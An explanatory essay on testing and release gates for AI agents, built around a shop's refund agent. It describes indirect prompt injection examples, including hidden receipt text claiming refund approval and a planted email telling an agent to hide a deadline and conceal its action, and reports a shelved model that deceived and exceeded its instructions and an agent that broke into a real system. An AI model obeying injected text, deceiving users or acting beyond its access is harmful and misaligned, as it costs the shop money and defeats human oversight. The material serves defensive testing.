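A flight controller has to cope with bad weather, but nobody chooses the gusts to make it fail. People who want money from the shop will look for the message the agent handles worst. They can try many messages and share the ones that work, so a failure rate measured on ordinary complaints is a poor guide to how often the agent will fail against them.

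In a prompt injection, an attacker writes text that the model treats as instructions. The attack is indirect if the attacker plants the text in something the agent reads while working, such as a web page or an attached file. A customer could attach a receipt with a line in white letters stating that a manager has approved a £150 refund.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to look for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email contained instructions to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In nearly all scenarios, a successful attack also required the agent to hide what it had done when it wrote its final reply. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates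 from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. Dziemian and colleagues call the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to provoke. Real attackers usually know less, but they can adapt over several messages, which the competition did not allow.

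Newer models resist these attacks better. VentureBeat and The Decoder report results that Anthropic published for its own models:

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a computer's screen, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
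| Claude Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 15 | 2.0% |

Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. This is a large improvement, but the results for Opus 4.6 show how much an attack success rate depends on the agent's surroundings and the number of attempts. Testers can't calculate the success rate for repeated attempts from the rate for a single attempt. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had been independent, attackers would have reached a 79 per cent success rate after eight attempts, but they needed 200. Attacks evidently succeeded quickly in some scenarios and failed many times in others. A release gate therefore has to specify how many attempts the attackers get and what they know.

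A fixed set of attacks also goes out of date. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Gray Swan had run its competition six times by August 2026 and describes a newer contest that targets complete agents in their production harnesses. Between contests, a developer can use an automated attacker. Anthropic tests its browser agent with one that tries and combines techniques known to work.

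Even a 2 per cent success rate would be far too high for brakes. The shop can rely less on that number by limiting what a successful attacker gains. If the harness refunds only the card that paid, and never more than the price, the white text on the receipt can at most get a customer their own money back. If the agent can open only the orders of the customer it is talking to, no message can make it reveal another customer's address. Engineers can test both limits in the harness without predicting what an attacker will write.

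### Which changes require a new test?

An aircraft may keep the same flight-control software for years, but Anthropic released its Mythos 5 model in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by 9 November, when it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The shop's staff may also change the agent's prompt every week.

Under US aviation rules, a change to an approved aircraft is minor if it has no appreciable effect on strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major, and the maker has to give the regulator evidence to support them. When engineers change flight software, they trace which requirements and code the change affects and repeat the relevant tests.

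Nobody can trace a sentence in a prompt that way. If the shop adds "be generous to loyal customers", the agent may also become quicker to repeat a refund after a timeout. The shop should rerun all its tests with mocked tools after any change to the prompt or the model. The rerun takes hours of computing, whereas repeating an aircraft's flight tests would take months. Qi and colleagues recommend replaying past incidents, successful attacks and invented edge cases after every change to the model, the memory rules or the code around the tools.

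Lonkar would sort changes by their possible consequences before testing begins, with new wording at the bottom and new access to money or private data at the top. For the refund agent, the following rules would be reasonable:

| Change | Stages to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, or a new version of the same one | All of them, starting with mocked tools |
| New prompt or refund policy | Mocked tools, attack tests and a short canary release |
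| New harness code | Code tests, mocked tools and the sandbox |
| New tool | Mocked tools, the sandbox and attack tests, then approval mode |
| Higher refund limit | Attack tests, then a canary release at the new limit |
| Update to the payment company's software | Sandbox, after correcting the mocked tool |

The safeguards need retesting too. Qin and colleagues check whether the rest of the system can still call an upgraded skill, whether existing policies still restrict it, whether its behaviour has become less safe, and whether the stop and rollback procedures still work. A refund agent with a new store-credit tool could pass every old test even though its daily cap counts only card refunds and so doesn't limit store credit.

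### Two proposed gates

Qi and colleagues propose three tiers of release criteria:

| Tier | Test | Main criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Replay of past failures | No failures return among the most serious cases, and the agent breaks no policy |
| 1 | Simulation, sandbox and attacks | Catastrophic events stay below a limit such as 0.1 per cent, successful attacks stay below a set limit, and there are no serious data leaks |
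| 2 | Shadow deployment or canary release | Few anomalies, with automatic rollback after a violation |

To show that catastrophic events occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of runs, a tester needs 3,000 runs without one. At a rate of 0.1 per cent in service, a shop with 2,000 complaints a day would have two catastrophes a day. The rate in service should be lower, because stress tests are harder than ordinary work. But Qi and colleagues don't show how to calculate the difference, so their 0.1 per cent figure is better read as an example than as a safe limit.

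Lonkar's scheme is for agents that propose changes to themselves, though it would suit any update. The developer freezes the candidate and tests it on cases that nobody used to build it. The candidate must beat the current version on at least one measure by a margin fixed in advance, and must not fall too far below an older reference version on any protected measure. It must also pass every mandatory check, whatever its average score. If it meets all these conditions, it enters a canary release.

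Comparing each update with the same fixed reference prevents a slow decline. If each update could be 2 points worse than the last, ten updates could leave the agent 20 points worse even if all of them passed the gate. Lonkar lets the developer replace the reference only after a separate comparison, and adds up the permitted losses. With a limit of 2 points for the candidate and three replacements at 1 point each, the agent can end up at most 5 points below the original.

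The scheme also corrects for a grader that is too generous. Lonkar simulated 3,000 series of ten candidates, with a grader that overstated every improvement by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A gate that used the grader's scores without checking them accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of the series. A gate that first checked the scores against a more reliable method accepted no harmful candidates. However, with 5,000 test cases and 5,000 grader checks per measure, this stricter gate accepted only 53 to 76 per cent of the candidates that were better. Few companies could afford to have people do that many checks for every update. The simulation involved no real agent, so it supports the scheme's statistics but does not show that the whole scheme is useful.

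### A gate for the refund agent

A shop with 2,000 complaints a day might set these criteria for letting a new version issue refunds alone:

| Part of the gate | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The harness blocks refunds above the price, to another card, or above £100 without approval. Tests have exercised every decision in this code |
| Duplicate refunds | In 1,500 simulated timeouts after payment, the agent never requests a second refund |
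| Correct decisions | With about 460 cases for each version, the 95 per cent confidence interval rules out a drop of more than 5 points from the current version |
| Fairness | Changing only the customer's name alters the decision no more often than repeating the identical complaint does |
| Coverage | Every tool, type of error and written rule has come up at least 20 times, and testers have tried to provoke every forbidden action |
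| Attacks | Testers who know the prompt and the tools have two weeks, and never break a fixed rule or obtain another customer's data |
| Canary release | The agent handles 5 per cent of complaints for two weeks, with refunds up to £50 and no broken fixed rules |
| Approval | A manager who did not build the agent reads the list of known faults and signs |

The figure of 1,500 timeouts comes from the harm the shop will accept. Suppose it tolerates one duplicate in 100,000 refunds, and 1 refund in 200 times out after the money has gone. If $p$ is the chance that the agent then asks again, the shop needs

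$$\frac{p}{200} \le \frac{1}{100{,}000}, \quad \text{so} \quad p \le 0.002$$

By the rule of three, showing that the agent issues duplicates in fewer than 0.002 of timeouts takes $3/0.002 = 1{,}500$ staged timeouts without a duplicate. Supporting the same claim with ordinary refunds would take 300,000 runs without one. Staging timeouts tests only for duplicates caused by timeouts, and the result isn't valid if the agent recognises that they are staged.

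Testing each version on about 460 cases gives an 80 per cent chance of passing if both are right 92 per cent of the time. The canary release covers 1,400 complaints, so even a clean result can't rule out that the agent breaks a rule in 1 case out of 470. The shop relies mainly on code in the harness to enforce the fixed rules, and uses the canary release to check that this code is running as intended.

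### Who decides on a release?

Model developers decide separately whether to release a model before any shop can use it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected a major improvement, especially in work without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

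The decision shows that a laboratory's internal release check can stop a valuable product. But neither report gives the threshold that the model missed, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI set it in advance or would apply it again if a competitor launched a similar product.

Other results require more judgement. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but performed about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Under Lonkar's scheme, Anthropic would have had to state beforehand how large a decline it would accept.

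Company leaders make the final decision under these policies. In OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the leadership decides, and a board committee can review the decision. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who also works for the company. This arrangement is closer to the car industry's internal assessors than to aviation's outside regulator.

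A new Illinois law is the first in the US to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Because the law requires annual audits rather than certification of each model, several versions could enter service between two audits at the pace of Anthropic's 2026 releases. The law also covers only large developers, so nobody outside the shop has to examine the refund agent.

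### Strict gates or limited release?

The main argument for strict release criteria is that monitoring often finds harm late. Anthropic discovered in August 2026 that one of its agents had broken into a real system in January. An agent can also repeat a mistake in thousands of conversations at once, and the people it harms may never have agreed to deal with it.

Supporters of limited release with monitoring can argue that strict release criteria are only as reliable as the tests used to check them. Simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones, and models can recognise many tests as tests. A shop might spend months proving that its agent works in a sandbox and still learn more from a week of real complaints. If staff currently pay 1 refund in 1,000 twice, delaying an agent with half that error rate leaves customers and the shop worse off. Long approval times can also slow repairs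 to an agent already in service.

A canary release is a poor substitute for a gate when one failure is unacceptable. It works when the shop can detect a mistake quickly, limit its size and correct it, such as a mistaken £40 refund to the right card. Limiting the number of users helps less if each one can do great harm. For this reason, Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

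The refund agent needs different criteria for different actions. Passing the gate is enough for small refunds because the harness caps the loss, but no program can reliably check whether an email contains a promise the shop can't keep. Emails about legal claims should still need staff approval, even if the agent has written 1,000 of them without a mistake.
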